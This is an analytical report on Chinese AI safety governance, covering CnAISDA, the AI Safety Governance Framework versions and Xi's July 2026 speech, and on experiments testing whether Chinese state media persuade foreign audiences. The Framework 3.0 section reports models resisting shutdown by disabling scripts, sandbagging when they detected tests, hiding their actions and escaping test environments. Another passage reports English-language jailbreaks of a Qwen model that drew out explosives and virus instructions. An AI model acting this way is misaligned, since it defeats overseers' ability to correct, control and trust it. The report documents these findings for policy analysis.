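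### The case that safety talk is for foreigners

The sceptics' best evidence is a set of national standards for generative AI that took effect on 1 November 2025. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China and meet its standards. According to China Media Project, the standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions in every language the service supports, and update it at least once a month.

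Sample questions for these tests treat advocacy of human rights, or of democracy in Taiwan, as a possible threat to the state. In *Guided Intelligence*, a later China Media Project report, Colville, Yang and colleagues found only one question about biological weapons. It was about how someone could use online platforms to accuse a country, without evidence, of developing them. A Western safety tester would want to know whether the model could help somebody make such a weapon. The sample may not be typical of the questions companies use, since they also have their own unpublished tests.

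The standards also cast doubt on a pledge that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. The companies promised "red teaming", or attacking their own models to find weaknesses. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and Western developers agreed on safeguards against catastrophe. But China Media Project points out that ten of the 17 companies had contributed to the standards, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024. The red teaming they promised may largely have meant the political tests that the regulator was about to require. People who read only the English version of the pledge would not have known this.

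Colville and colleagues found a similar problem in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a list of AI risks and countermeasures published in September 2025 by a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration. The Chinese text warns that illegal content could threaten "ideological security", but the English text omits the phrase. They also think the reference to "catastrophic risks" was probably meant for readers abroad. An expert commentary published with the framework said it aimed to "gain international trust" and prepare the way for Chinese AI to expand globally. *Guided Intelligence*, which was funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency and concentrates on Chinese information control, nonetheless accepts that influential Chinese scientists take the risks of superintelligence seriously.

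Yaqiu Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026), published by the Jamestown Foundation, another American think tank, adds examples from diplomacy. In September 2024, China did not sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, and it refused to endorse a plan for the responsible military use of AI that dozens of countries supported. It has also joined statements about respecting cultural diversity in AI while using algorithms to police ethnic minorities. These examples are good reasons to doubt that China is a responsible AI power in general, but they are weaker evidence of whether its leaders fear losing control of AI. The United States also declined to join a declaration on military AI in early 2026.

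A government that censors chatbots can also worry about catastrophes. After the companies signed their pledge, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, asked them to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that CAICT referred them to the frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic use to manage dangerous capabilities. CAICT would have had little reason to mention those frameworks if it cared only about political content. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety tests, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

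### CnAISDA and the case for a change of policy

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) makes the most detailed argument for a real change. The Carnegie study draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language texts. It describes how a group of well-connected experts, some of whom had worried about catastrophic risks for years, created the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They presented it in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Its eight founding members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI and CAICT. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who both signed some of the scientists' joint statements, spoke at the launch, and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying promoted the association in an English-language newspaper.

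Concordia AI reported that CnAISDA had received "extensive coverage in Chinese state media", although no government representative had yet publicly endorsed it. The scientists' statements received almost no coverage, even though some of the same people had signed them. It is easier for a state journalist to write about a Chinese association that presents itself abroad as the country's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes than about a list of demands from an international group.

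The association's launch document mentions "various consensuses formed within the scientific community", without naming any. It calls for agreement on red lines and for warnings about AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". This is much closer to the scientists' position than anything in the foreign ministry's speeches. The Chinese version keeps the red lines and the existential risks but gives development more prominence. Where the English text says countries want to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", the Chinese text has "AI development and safety governance".

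The association's name differs in the same way, with "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese. Singer and colleagues also found that the association had an English-only website and appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute had been founded with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad, and the government probably supported it mostly to take part in international discussions.

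Singer and colleagues think the experts used the government's interest in foreign meetings to gain a platform for concerns they already held, though a sceptic could use the same evidence. They also saw signs that these concerns were reaching the leadership. The Politburo warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" in the readout of its April 2025 study session on AI. According to Concordia AI, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo at that session, warned publicly in July that humans could lose control of AI that improves itself.

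MIRI's collection of Chinese statements adds more examples, but it is weaker evidence than the Carnegie study because MIRI set out to compile encouraging statements, and nearly all those by officials come from international documents or speeches to international audiences. In one, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition in AI could become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people neglect. Concordia AI notes that Chinese officials rarely use this label, and that in finance they had tended to follow it with action. A sceptic can fairly answer that a government would especially want to sound responsible at Davos.

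Evidence from inside China suggests that concern is real but not especially urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* says that people in Chinese industry were still thinking mainly about American chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright.

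CnAISDA did acquire a public role in China. On 26 July 2025, the day after the scientists finished their meeting in Shanghai, it hosted a session at WAIC with Hinton, Yao and Bengio. Its members released an expanded version of the companies' pledge there, adding international cooperation and protection against risks from the most advanced AI. The Chinese technology site IT Home reported that CAICT would work with the companies to put the pledge into practice and so contribute "Chinese wisdom and Chinese strength" to AI safety worldwide. The new version was closer to the scientists' concerns, and IT Home presented it as a national achievement.

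The association may not keep this role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the planned intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai, now WAICO, would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That would move the work from experts who signed the scientists' statements to a body that diplomats promote mainly as a way to help developing countries.

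### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi's keynote at WAIC on 17 July 2026 is the most authoritative Chinese statement about these risks so far, and foreign guests praised it in state media. Xi asked how people should get along with thinking machines and said AI must always remain under human control. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. He also supported open-source AI and said AI should not weaken the cultures of other nations.

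DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, asked five specialists what the speech and the conference meant. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noticed that Xi had used the term "loss of control" (失控). Earlier Chinese policy often called for "controllable" AI, which could mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. "Loss of control" more clearly suggests a system that goes wrong. Xi had used the term in January at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general, but the speech was his first known use of it specifically about AI.

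Arcesati still doubted that Chinese leaders shared the international AI safety community's concern about "alignment", or making advanced systems pursue the goals people intend. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to define human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power. That idea could justify research on runaway AI, but also tighter political supervision of the industry.

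Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was more encouraged, and called the speech part of a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She wrote that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it only briefly, whereas Xi had given it a prominent place. He had also discussed it at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu thought Chinese officials had paid little attention to dangerous models while Chinese companies were far behind, and became more interested as the companies approached the frontier. She did not claim to know whether the change was strategic or opportunistic. China still placed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

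Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected practical results, probably more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thought Xi's promises of equality and respect for other cultures were addressed to developing countries, and doubted that the Chinese government would put those promises ahead of its political interests. Both could be right, since Xi was speaking to Chinese companies and foreign governments at once. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was in Shanghai, described officials on stage using careful language that companies would interpret as guidance.

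Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Lu noted how prominently he had placed the phrase, and Arcesati thought it might show concern about flaws in model design. The phrase makes more sense when read alongside the AI Safety Governance Framework, which uses both terms as categories. In the framework's current version, inherent risks are faults in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Secondary risks are effects on society, the environment and ethics, including AI that escapes human control. The framework already included both categories in 2025, so Xi was probably using the vocabulary of Chinese technical experts rather than a phrase invented for foreigners.

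### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The same committee published the next version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026. In its preface, *Framework 3.0* warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and says people should watch carefully whether its speed and direction could go beyond what humans can predict and control. One of the framework's five principles is about preventing loss of control, and the committee promises to study common guidelines for dealing with catastrophic risks.

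The authors cite industry reports that some models did not stop when told to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of their test environments and entered real computer systems. A year earlier in Shanghai, the scientists had warned about this kind of deception.

The framework also includes much that a sceptic would expect. It calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), although it also says development and safety deserve equal weight. It lists export controls by "individual countries" as a supply-chain risk, which turns a Chinese complaint about American policy into an AI safety problem. This is easier in Chinese because *anquan* covers the security of supplies as well as the safety of machines. The framework also names WAICO as an "authoritative" platform for international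 cooperation.

China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an interview with the law professor Wen Yuheng, says that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a guide when they supervise AI products. Such guidance can matter a great deal in China because a company that needs a regulator's approval has good reason to follow the regulator's advice.

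Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a short Chinese report, reproduces an announcement from the regulator's social media account. The announcement says the series of frameworks puts Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into effect, but it does not mention catastrophic risks, self-improving AI or loss of control. If the committee had added these subjects to the framework mainly to make China look responsible, the announcement would probably have mentioned them. The foreign ministry did mention the framework the next day, when a reporter asked about AI's dangers.

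### Is the message the same at home and abroad?

Chinese officials discuss serious AI risks with both domestic and foreign audiences, so the language is not only for foreigners. The clearest evidence is a phrase about monitoring, warning and emergency response. It appeared in a domestic party document, the Politburo's April 2025 readout, more than a year before Xi used a longer version in front of foreign guests in Shanghai in July 2026. The committee repeated Xi's version almost word for word in the framework that September.

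Other evidence comes from documents that few foreigners would read. In February 2025 the government added AI to the risks that officials must monitor under the national emergency plan, alongside animal epidemics and financial irregularities, according to Concordia AI. Concordia AI also found that experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, had quoted Hinton and the scientists' Venice meeting in a commentary on the first version of the framework. The commentary appeared in *China Information Security*, a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body. Chinese experts were using the scientists' work to interpret policy for one another, while the central news outlets largely ignored it.

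The emphasis changes with the audience. CnAISDA puts safety first in English and development first in Chinese, and the English version of the 2025 framework omits "ideological security". These differences soften China's political priorities for foreigners, but the concern about catastrophe is present at home too.

Chinese AI products have sometimes protected foreign users less well than Chinese ones. Colville and colleagues tested an older model from Alibaba's Qwen family and found that simple tricks in English could make it explain how to produce explosives and deadly viruses. The same tricks did not work in Chinese. Many of these problems seemed to be fixed in a newer Qwen model, at least in English. If the companies had cared only about their reputation abroad, they would probably have secured the English answers first.

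### Does it cost China anything?

China has so far given up little to support its claim of responsibility. The companies' pledge and the framework are voluntary, and CnAISDA has no visible power to delay a model. In November 2024, Xi agreed with US president Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. This is a real limit, but few generals would want to cross it. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations rates China's willingness to make and keep strong international commitments on AI safety as "low".

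Open models are the hardest test of China's claim of responsibility. In the new framework, the committee admits that users can remove the safeguards from an open-source model and that developers cannot fix every copy. The scientists in London had proposed delaying the release of the most dangerous models for much the same reason. But free open models have made Chinese AI popular around the world, and Schaefer thinks they give China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. Restricting them would therefore be a sacrifice. Xi reaffirmed his support for open models in July.

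Some signs of restraint appeared in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the Kimi model's use in cyberattacks. In October it covered new Chinese export controls on AI and said they would not end the release of open models. Companies took the first three steps, and the export controls may have purposes other than safety. When Chinese media discussed possible restrictions on open models in the summer, Arcesati could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or about losing valuable technology.

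Stronger evidence would be a case in which regulators stopped a leading Chinese company from releasing a profitable model because it might escape control or help someone make a weapon. Neither the sceptics nor the optimists have pointed to one.

### Which came first, Chinese concern or foreign attention?

Chinese experts and officials were concerned about AI safety before foreign governments took up the subject, but many of the institutions they built followed foreign examples. Most of the dates below come from Singer and colleagues, and others come from Concordia AI and MIRI.

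| Date | In China or by Chinese officials | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Fu Ying leads work on principles for safe and controllable AI | |
| 2021 | Science ministry publishes norms calling for AI to remain under human control | |
| May 2023 | | Center for AI Safety publishes a statement on extinction risk, with Chinese signatories |
| July 2023 | Ambassador Zhang Jun tells the UN Security Council that people must be able to press a "stop button" | |
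| October–November 2023 | Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative | Bletchley summit; Britain and the US announce safety institutes |
| May 2024 | | Companies make safety commitments in Seoul; one Chinese company signs |
| July 2024 | Party leaders call for a system to supervise AI safety | |
| December 2024 | 17 companies sign a Chinese pledge | |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA launches in Paris | Ten jurisdictions have safety institutes by the Paris summit |
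| July 2026 | Xi warns of loss of control over AI | |

The science ministry's norms of 2021 are hard to explain as a response to foreign pressure, since they came two years before the first government summit on AI safety. By contrast, CnAISDA's founders became interested in an institute after Britain and the US had announced theirs, and several Chinese panellists publicly supported the idea in June 2024 after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it. The companies' pledge resembled the one made in Seoul seven months earlier, though it put less emphasis on defining the risks that should halt development.

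Governments often copy one another's safety rules to save work, so imitation does not make a policy insincere. The dates also fit Lu's explanation that China's leaders may have paid more attention because Chinese models had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already noted growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the previous version of the framework, nine months before Xi's speech.

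### Have rules or budgets changed?

China's technical guidance has changed considerably. In January 2025 the standards committee proposed a system of 24 current and future standards, including planned ones on loss of control and on keeping models in line with human intentions. In 2026 the committee made the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, one of its six priorities for AI safety standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Officials also have a political instruction to go further, because Xi called for laws as well as technical guidance.

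China's binding rules concentrate on other problems, such as political content, deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. Rules on AI services that imitate people took effect in July 2026, according to a weekly digest from a Chinese state engineering centre, and Concordia AI reported that China has also banned AI partners for minors. These rules impose real duties on companies and some protect vulnerable people, so they support a modest claim to responsibility. But they do not include the requirement the scientists had asked for in Venice, that a company prove its most advanced model will stay under control.

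There is less evidence of spending on safety. In January 2025 China created a national AI industry fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), according to Colville and colleagues, and several provinces have funds of their own. Five months later, CnAISDA had no visible budget. Universities and state laboratories do pay for safety research, and Concordia AI regularly finds new technical papers by their staff. Still, these figures make it hard to argue that the government gives safety the same weight as development.

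### How a policy can be sincere and good for China's image

A government can adopt a policy because it works and also publicise it to look good. CnAISDA served both purposes from the beginning. It gave officials a way into international meetings and worried scientists a platform at home. The government might not have supported the scientists if the association had offered China no prestige. In earlier decades, the wish to look responsible similarly helped persuade Chinese officials to join arms control treaties.

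Commercial interests can have the same effect. The commentary on the 2025 framework said openly that safety would help Chinese AI win trust abroad. China Media Project rightly presents this as evidence of a public relations motive. But foreign customers will stop trusting a model that helps criminals, so a company that wants their business also has a reason to make its model safer. The motive becomes a problem when customers cannot check whether the model is safer, because a well-written promise may then be enough to win their trust.

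State media can also use a serious speech for publicity without making it less serious. In August 2026, Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) reached foreign newsrooms through a press-release service. To advertise Chinese leadership, it opened with four questions about AI, the first being how people should coexist with thinking machines, and then quoted Xi's speech. A month later the standards committee introduced its new framework, 130 pages of technical guidance, as part of the search for answers to "four questions of the times", very likely the same four.

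Critics reasonably fear that China will use safety talks as "performative cover" for complaints about export controls, as ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* puts it. The framework's entry on supply chains gives this fear some support. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) suggested watching whom China sends to future talks, because technical experts would be a better sign than diplomats.

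It is also possible that Chinese leaders have not settled on a policy. A few months before Xi's speech in Shanghai, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that the government had raised AI safety for discussion but that its leaders "haven't made up their mind". This would explain why officials write about catastrophe in technical guidance, leave most of the guidance voluntary and continue to support open models. The government would not need to warn its own engineers about models that disable their shutdown scripts if its concern were invented for foreign audiences, but it would probably have made it compulsory to act on the warnings if it were thoroughly alarmed.

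## Who sees Chinese state media abroad and whether it changes minds

Coverage of China's AI safety policy can improve the country's reputation abroad only if foreigners see it and it changes what they think. Mattingly and Sundquist (2021), in *When Does Online Public Diplomacy Succeed?*, put the Chinese government's spending on reaching foreign audiences at nearly $8 billion a year, compared with more than $2 billion for American public diplomacy. Researchers can fairly easily trace a story from Beijing to a foreign website, but they have a much harder time finding out who reads it there.

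### From People's Daily to an Australian newswire

The Global Times article that opened with four questions about AI first appeared in Chinese on the front page of People's Daily on 13 August 2026. Global Times had an English version on its website by eleven that night. The next day PR Newswire, which distributes announcements for paying clients, sent it out, and the Australian news agency AAP carried it on its press-release service. An article for Chinese readers had reached a foreign news agency's website in about a day, which is a good example of how internal and external propaganda have merged.

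AAP did not report the story itself. According to a note under the text, outside organisations supply the releases and AAP has no part in creating them. An editor who wanted to use this one would have had to check it. For example, Global Times says WAICO has 38 founding members, but the foreign ministry counted 29 in July. More countries may have joined since, but the release does not explain the difference.

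Most of the Global Times article is about Chinese industry and aid, including fish farming in Cambodia and a weather-warning system in Djibouti. It also quotes a New York Times commentary saying that the United States treats advanced AI models like nuclear weapons, while China treats them like nuclear energy, "a lower-risk technology to be shared and commercialized to win friends". Global Times used this to praise China's openness, but the description of AI as "lower-risk" fits poorly with the article's other message, that China takes the dangers seriously.

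Chinese state media also reach readers abroad through Xinhua's foreign-language services. On 16 September 2026, Xinhua's Arabic service reported on the previous day's foreign ministry briefing, where Guo Jiakun acknowledged the risks of AI. Arabic has separate words for security (*amn*) and safety (*salama*), so the translator had to choose between them for the Chinese word *anquan*. The report uses *amn* where Guo gives development and *anquan* equal importance, and *salama* in the name of the AI Safety Governance Framework. It also says that China wanted to stop AI from getting out of control. Buttons above the text let readers share it on Facebook and Twitter.

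Chinese state media also reach people who never visit their websites. CGTN broadcasts in seven languages, according to The Diplomat's *China's Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (2024), and Foreign Affairs (2024) reported that Xinhua was placing its content in foreign newspapers. *Dictating the Agenda* (Cooley and Dukalskis, 2025) draws on a database of content-sharing agreements involving Chinese and Russian state media. Under such an agreement, readers may find Xinhua's account of a Chinese AI policy in their local paper. But an agreement does not show which articles the local editors chose to print.

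### How many people it reaches

AAP's page and Xinhua's Arabic page do not show how many people read them. The number of websites that carry a press release does not measure readership either, since a release can appear on hundreds of sites without anyone opening it.

The most useful audience figures come from TikTok. *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026) searched the app for "#China" in February 2025 and, from the accounts it found, collected 316 videos by 24 state media accounts and 3,321 by 204 influencers who portrayed China favourably. About 5 per cent of the state media videos had reached roughly 2.5 million views, compared with 10 per cent of the influencers' videos. State outlets can therefore occasionally reach a very large audience, but these figures count views rather than people and cover videos about China in general. Even the influencers' videos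 appeared in users' feeds fairly rarely compared with non-political content.

State media also tend to attract people who are already sympathetic. Incerti and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Naoki Egami and others in which few people chose to watch CGTN, and those who did already liked China. CGTN was most persuasive to the people who were least likely to choose it.

People may still watch a state media video if an app shows it to them. Incerti and colleagues built a copy of TikTok and let most participants skip any video. On average, these people watched 27 per cent of each state media video, about the same as for videos by pro-China influencers and more than the 20 per cent for those by popular entertainers. Participants under 30 watched only 18 per cent of each state media video. It is harder to get people to read a written dispatch, because they have to click on it first.

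An experiment in Taiwan shows how hard it is to get people to read political news. Kao (2026), in *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, gave participants a personal link to a news website, reminded them daily to use it, and offered them about five US dollars for reading an average of three minutes a day. Only half ever opened the site. Chinese diplomats cannot expect more attention from unpaid readers who happen to see a headline about AI governance.

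### Experiments on persuasion

Researchers can avoid the problem of who chooses to watch by assigning the material at random. The broadest such test is *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues, 2023), which covered 19 countries on six continents. The table compares it with the experiments from India, Taiwan and the United States. Two of the results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If 100 people were ranked by how much they like China, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle to about 54th from the bottom.

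| Experiment | Participants | Material | Comparison group | Effect on views of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattingly and colleagues | 6,276 in 19 countries | Two state media videos | Two nature videos | Preference for China's political model over the American one rose from 16% to 54% |
| Mattingly and Sundquist | 4,677 in India | Five tweets by Chinese diplomats or the foreign ministry | Five tweets about entertainment | Friendly tweets: up about 0.1 standard deviations. Attacks on the US: no effect at first, negative after a border clash |
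| Kao | 949 in Taiwan | Two weeks' access to political news from a pro-Beijing outlet | Entertainment news, or no website | Up 0.21 standard deviations |
| Incerti and colleagues | About 8,600 in the US | Four minutes of short videos | Non-political videos | Influencers: up. State media: down |

#### Nineteen countries

Mattingly and colleagues ran their experiment in 2022, in local languages, in countries including Kenya, Indonesia, Mexico, Egypt, Australia and Britain. They chose videos typical of each government's outlets. The Chinese political videos showed a government responding to people's needs, and the economic ones showed it reducing poverty and building infrastructure. Some participants watched two Chinese videos, some watched two American ones, and others watched one of each.

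Participants then said whether they would prefer a Chinese or an American political model for their own country, which of the two economic models they would prefer, and which country they would prefer as world leader. Domino Theory reports that they answered on a six-point scale. One of the researchers wrote in The Diplomat that the Chinese videos raised the share who preferred the Chinese economic model from 30 to 58 per cent.

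Many of the people behind these large percentage shifts may have changed their views only slightly. A six-point scale has no midpoint, so a person who moves one step, from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one, counts as having switched sides. The journal version, *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), describes the result more modestly in its abstract, saying that the average respondent went from a slight preference for the American model to a slight preference for the Chinese one.

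Showing people one American video along with one Chinese video also reduced the effect. In this group, 32 per cent preferred the Chinese political model and 40 per cent the Chinese economic model. Seeing both countries' messages is closer to ordinary life, where someone who reads Xinhua's version of a briefing may also read the Associated Press's.

Many participants knew little about China to begin with. *Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco, 2023) reports that 43 per cent of those who saw only nature videos thought China had a democratic political system. Two videos can make a large difference to someone who has heard little else about the country. Foreigners probably know even less about China's AI rules, and could be open to persuasion there too.

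The effect was strongest in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. The least receptive regions included the Middle East and North Africa, Europe, North America and Oceania. The Global Times release in Australia and Xinhua's Arabic report therefore addressed audiences that were harder to persuade.

The participants answered questions after watching, and Mazzocco wrote that the long-term effects still needed research. *The Effects of Television News Propaganda* (Pan, Shao and Xu, 2020) reports an experiment in China in which videos imitating state news changed viewers' policy preferences for up to 48 hours. Those viewers had grown up with state television, so the result may not apply to foreign audiences, and two days is a short time for judging effects on a country's reputation.

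#### The backlash in the United States

The United States was not one of the 19 countries, and Americans reacted differently. Incerti and colleagues found that people whose feeds included state media liked China less and reported more anger than people who saw only non-political videos. Before collecting their data, they had predicted that state media would make Americans like China more. Among the smaller group who had to watch every video, the decline in liking for China was about as large but not statistically significant.

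Part of the difference comes from the videos. Two of the most damaging showed China's foreign ministry criticising American policy, and others displayed Chinese power. The most persuasive influencer videos showed modern cities, electric vehicles and infrastructure. Participants in the two experiments also answered different questions, which matters because a person can admire the Chinese economy and still dislike China.

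Both state media and influencer videos nudged Americans towards supporting trade and security cooperation with China. Neither kind of video affected how many people clicked to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over Tiananmen. The researchers do not know how long any of the changes lasted.

#### Five tweets and two weeks of news

Articles about AI governance are mostly text, so the experiments in India and Taiwan are closer to them in form. Mattingly and Sundquist showed some Indian participants friendly tweets, including two about Chinese medical donations during the pandemic, and showed others tweets that portrayed the United States as a threat to peace. The friendly tweets slightly improved opinions of China's government and people, even right after Chinese and Indian soldiers fought a deadly battle on the border in June 2020. The tweets criticizing the United States made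 no difference before the battle and worsened opinions of China after it.

The foreign ministry's statements on AI usually combine both kinds of message. Ma Zhaoxu offered training courses and health care technology in the same speech in which he warned of hegemony. If other foreigners respond as the Indian participants did, the offers would help China slightly, and the criticism would have no effect or do harm. But none of the Indian participants saw a message that combined the two, and Kenyan readers may be more receptive to criticism of Washington than Indians were in the summer of 2020.

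Kao's experiment is the most realistic of the four. The participants did not normally read the China Times, a Taiwanese media group whose owner has large business interests in China. For the two weeks before Taiwan's January 2020 election, some of them had access to a site with 106 of its unaltered political articles. They could read as much as they wanted, alongside their usual news. Kao surveyed the participants the day after the election. Access to the site had made people see China more favourably and as less of a threat.

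The average combines opposite reactions. Participants who belonged to neither political camp, or to the one friendlier to Beijing, moved towards China, but there was some evidence that those already sceptical of China became more hostile. People who had paid little attention to politics changed their views most. Foreign diplomats and AI experts follow the subject closely, so they may be harder to persuade than the general public.

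One of Kao's questions, about Xi's leadership in world affairs, comes close to the idea of a "responsible major country". Two weeks of favourable news did not change participants' views on it. People can feel warmer towards China without concluding that it should lead, which is the conclusion the coverage of AI governance encourages. But Taiwan is an unusual case, since few foreign publics know as much about Beijing or have as much to fear from it.

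### Source labels and foreign voices

A "Chinese state media" label might make readers suspicious, but none of these four experiments measured its effect, which would require showing people the same article with and without the label.

These studies show that a visible source does not always prevent persuasion. The Chinese videos in the 19-country experiment had clear source labels, and the articles in Taiwan kept the China Times name. Kao also compared political news with entertainment news under the same name and found that only the political news changed people's views, so the name alone was not responsible. This comparison does not show whether the articles would have been more persuasive without the name.

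Influencers succeeded with Americans where state media failed, but Incerti and colleagues are cautious about attributing the difference to labels because the messages also differed. The influencers praised China, while the state outlets both praised China and attacked the United States. Americans might also have liked the influencers' videos of electric cars if CGTN had posted them.

There is better evidence on whether foreign speakers make pro-China messages more persuasive. In *How Useful is a Useful Idiot?*, McNamee and Liang ran experiments in which about 4,800 people in China and the United States watched American or Chinese speakers praise China's political model and the freedom and safety they felt there. Americans found the American speakers more persuasive, but Chinese participants responded no better to them than to the Chinese speakers.

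This casts some doubt on the value of Xinhua's "enthusiastic response" articles from Shanghai, which quoted foreign guests in Chinese for a mostly Chinese audience. The guests might have been more useful in the English edition, but Incerti and colleagues found no significant difference between Chinese influencers and American or European ones, so it is uncertain whether using foreign speakers helps even abroad.

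The speakers in these videos were not famous experts either. A reader might trust Geoffrey Hinton on AI because he won a Nobel Prize, whatever his nationality. But a sentence from Hinton in a newspaper report is much less persuasive than a video of someone talking directly to the viewer. An expert who praises China while warning of an AI takeover might also leave people more worried about Chinese AI. McNamee and Liang did not test any of this.

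### What this means for coverage of AI safety

None of these experiments tested a message about AI safety. They do show that state media can change foreign opinion when people watch or read them, so it would be wrong to dismiss the coverage as useless because it comes from Beijing. The American results are an equally good reason not to assume that it works.

The persuasive videos were mostly about things viewers could picture, such as new roads, growing incomes and modern cities. A report on China's support for a UN framework is duller and less memorable. Articles like the one from Global Times may do more to convince foreigners that Chinese AI is advanced than that China is careful with it. That could hurt China's image, because people who distrust a government are more afraid of a powerful technology it controls than a weak one.

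The experiments also measured opinions about subjects other than AI. A participant could prefer China's economic model without believing that Chinese companies test their AI models properly or that Beijing would keep an agreement to limit them.

The gap between forced and ordinary exposure matters most when estimating the size of the effect. If one in a hundred people in a country read an article about China's AI policy, and it moved them as much as the friendly tweets moved Indians, by 0.1 standard deviations, average opinion in the country would rise by 0.001 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change, a pollster would have to interview about 16 million people before the article appeared and another 16 million afterwards. Repeated coverage could add up to more, and a few officials might matter more than a million other readers, but national polls would be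 unlikely to show the effect of any single article.

Most foreigners also learn about China mainly from their own countries' journalists. Huang, Cook and Xie (2020), in *Large-scale Quantitative Evidence of Media Impact on Public Opinion toward China*, compared 267,907 New York Times articles with 101 surveys of Americans. The tone of the newspaper's coverage in one year accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in American opinion of China the next. This is a correlation, and journalists and the public may have reacted to the same events. Still, it suggests that the Associated Press's report on Guo's "fear-mongering" answer, which mentioned that Chinese leaders had themselves warned about AI, may have improved China's image in America more than anything Xinhua published that week.

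Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could show Xinhua's report on the September briefing to people in several countries, under Xinhua's name, a local newspaper's name or no name. Some versions could include a supportive sentence from a well-known foreign scientist. The researchers would ask participants how much they trust China to develop AI safely, and ask again a few weeks later. They should also show another group the article's headline among many others and count how many people click on it.

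## What surveys and governments' choices can show about China's reputation on AI

Nobody appears to have published such a test. For now, the evidence on what foreigners think of China's conduct on AI consists of opinion polls and governments' choices. These give a fair idea of China's reputation but are much weaker evidence of whether the media coverage improved it.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

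Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) comes closest to measuring China's reputation on AI. Pew, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Each figure in the table is a median, the result for the middle country when countries are ranked by result.

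| | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Respondents could say they had "a lot of", "some", "not too much" or "no" trust, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Pew counted "some" as trust, so even China's 27 per cent includes people who had only some trust. Pew Research Center (2025) names its parent charity, The Pew Charitable Trusts, as its primary funder.

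Trust varied widely around the median. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China to regulate AI than distrusted it, while only 13 per cent of Americans and 7 per cent of Japanese trusted it. At least half of the people in each of those four countries also trusted the United States, whose policies Chinese diplomats criticise, and majorities in Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia trusted the EU. These publics seem willing to trust any large power to regulate AI, so their answers are not clear evidence that China's appeal to developing countries has succeeded.

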